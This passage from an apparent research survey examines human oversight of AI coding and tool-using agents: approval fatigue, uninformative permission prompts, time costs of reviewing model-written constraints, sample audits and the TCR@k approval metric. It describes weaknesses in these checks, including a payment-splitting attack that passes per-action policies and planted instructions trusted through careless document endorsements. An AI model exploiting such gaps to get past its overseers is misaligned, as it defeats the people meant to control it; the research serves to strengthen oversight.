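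Recent evidence from coding agents is mostly about people approving single actions rather than constraints, but the work is similarly repetitive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

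Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. Careless testers getting through more prompts might also explain part of the decline during sessions, but even the early rate was low.

Approval prompts often give users too little information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A text pattern in a permission policy can be just as hard to judge.

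Past approvals are also a poor source of labels for a system that revises its own rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A system that treats each approval as evidence of safety may therefore label unsafe actions as safe.

### Is reviewing faster than writing?

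No published study seems to have compared how long people take to review model-written constraints on an AI system with how long they take to write their own. The closest comparison, in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, concerns ordinary programs. Seven master's students each had three verification tasks to do by hand and three to do with an AI assistant. Tasks took an average of 11.1 minutes by hand and 6.2 minutes with the assistant, and the success rate rose from 42.1% to 85.7%.

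The students had help that a reviewer of constraints usually lacks. The programs came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, and a verifier reported whether a specification passed, so the students didn't have to judge for themselves whether it was complete.

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which six people built models of a robot system. One participant needed 240 minutes to write the robot's behaviour model by hand, and a more experienced one needed 120. Checking and lightly editing generated models took far less time. But everyone started from the same generated material, and the reported accuracy is that of the generator, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors reviewers would catch.

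### Ways to reduce the load

The table estimates how much time several designs would take for the company with 200 tasks a day. The estimates use 0.75 approval requests per task, the average that *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) measured on AgentDojo's harmless tasks with one family of approval designs. The other quantities are invented.

| Design | What a person reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every constraint | 1,600 constraints at 20 seconds each | 8.9 hours a day |
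| Read only the plain-language reasons | 1,600 reasons at 8 seconds each | 3.6 hours a day |
| Judge example behaviours | 4 examples per task at 5 seconds each | 1.1 hours a day |
| Approve only wider permissions | 150 requests at 20 seconds each | 50 minutes a day |
| Review standing policies | 10 policies with 8 constraints each | 27 minutes, plus later changes |
| Audit a sample | The constraints for 10 tasks | 27 minutes a day |

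**Reasons in plain language** let people without technical training take part in the review, but they can differ from the code, as in the recipient rule of Alice's policy. They can also make a guess sound convincing. In a policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian showed in their 2025 talk, the constraint writer let an agent delete temporary files during a backup because the backup might create some. A reviewer could easily accept that explanation without asking whether the task needed the permission.

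**Example behaviours** let a reviewer judge what a rule does without reading the formula. Anyone who saw Alice's policy block "Re: Server down" would see that the result was wrong. Siu and colleagues recommend showing examples alongside formal rules, and Greenman and colleagues' results offer some support. When people judged whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, the researchers traced only about 11% of answers to a misconception.

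The examples have to include actions that the rule should forbid. In the study of program specifications, 106 of 110 generated specifications were equivalent to the experts' versions. Three of the other four left out a condition, such as requiring a list to be non-empty, and one was too strict. Examples that should have failed helped the model correct all four. But if the constraint writer also picks the examples, it will probably omit the same dangers from the examples as from the constraints.

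**Asking only when permissions widen** spares reviewers requests that couldn't give the agent more power. Progent, for example, applies narrower policies automatically. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that asks when a tool call goes beyond what the user has already approved. The user can then allow only that call or a wider set, such as any file in the same folder. In a study with 16 people, 41.9% of calls went through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool.

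These systems can miss harm that fits within existing permissions. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes an attack that splits a large payment into small ones. When the policy had no limit on the total, the attack succeeded under every approval method tested, because the policy allowed each small payment without further approval. Adding a limit on the total stopped the attack. Asking reviewers to approve changes that widen a policy also doesn't help if the initial policy is already too broad, unless someone reviews that policy separately.

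Reviewing each policy once can save the most time, since thousands of tasks may use the same rules. That makes it reasonable to spend a few hours on one policy, as Soteria's developers did. But a standing rule saves time only if it settles in advance a question that reviewers would otherwise have to decide for each task.

In Yan's study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Before the agent started, another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

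| Measure | Approve every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts during the task | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |

Participants in the rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. The time saving was small enough to be due to chance. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

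A short list of plain rules also hides some decisions from the reviewer, such as which tools count as "spending money" or "deleting something". Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult. If a user had chosen "never" for a category, the model's labels would have failed to block 14% of the tools in it, and a person who approved the rule would have had no reason to suspect this.

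**Auditing a sample** caps the reviewer's time and estimates how often the constraint writer makes mistakes, but it usually finds rare problems late. Suppose 1% of the company's tasks, or two a day, lack a needed constraint. A random daily sample of ten tasks has about a 10% chance of including one of them. Over 20 days the chance rises to 87%, but by then about 40 tasks have run without the constraint. If the reviewer recognises such an omission only half the time, the chance of finding one in 20 days falls to 63%. Sampling payments and deletions more heavily would help if mistakes there do the most harm.

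### Measuring how often an agent needs approval

Researchers at Microsoft have proposed a way to measure how much an agent can do without approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count the consequential actions, such as sending an email, that a security policy can't clear automatically. They add up these actions across all the tasks an agent completes. They also report the share of tasks that it completes with no more than k approvals:

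TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

TCR stands for "task completion rate", and TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approvals. The policies label data as trusted or untrusted. An action usually needs approval if untrusted material, such as an email from a stranger, could have influenced it.

The Prudentia agent takes these policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted before reading it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

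| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with data labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides, which also hides untrusted data from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, while the ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. The user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to act on what a stranger had written.

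The measure counts interruptions but doesn't assess the decisions people make when interrupted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, but few of Anthropic's testers did so. A careless endorsement could also do more damage than a careless approval, because it marks everything in the document as trusted, including any planted instructions.

The policies in these tests were also fixed in advance. If a model writes a new policy for each task, a fair count would include the time people spend reviewing those policies. Even if the agent never interrupts its user, that review could take nine hours a day.
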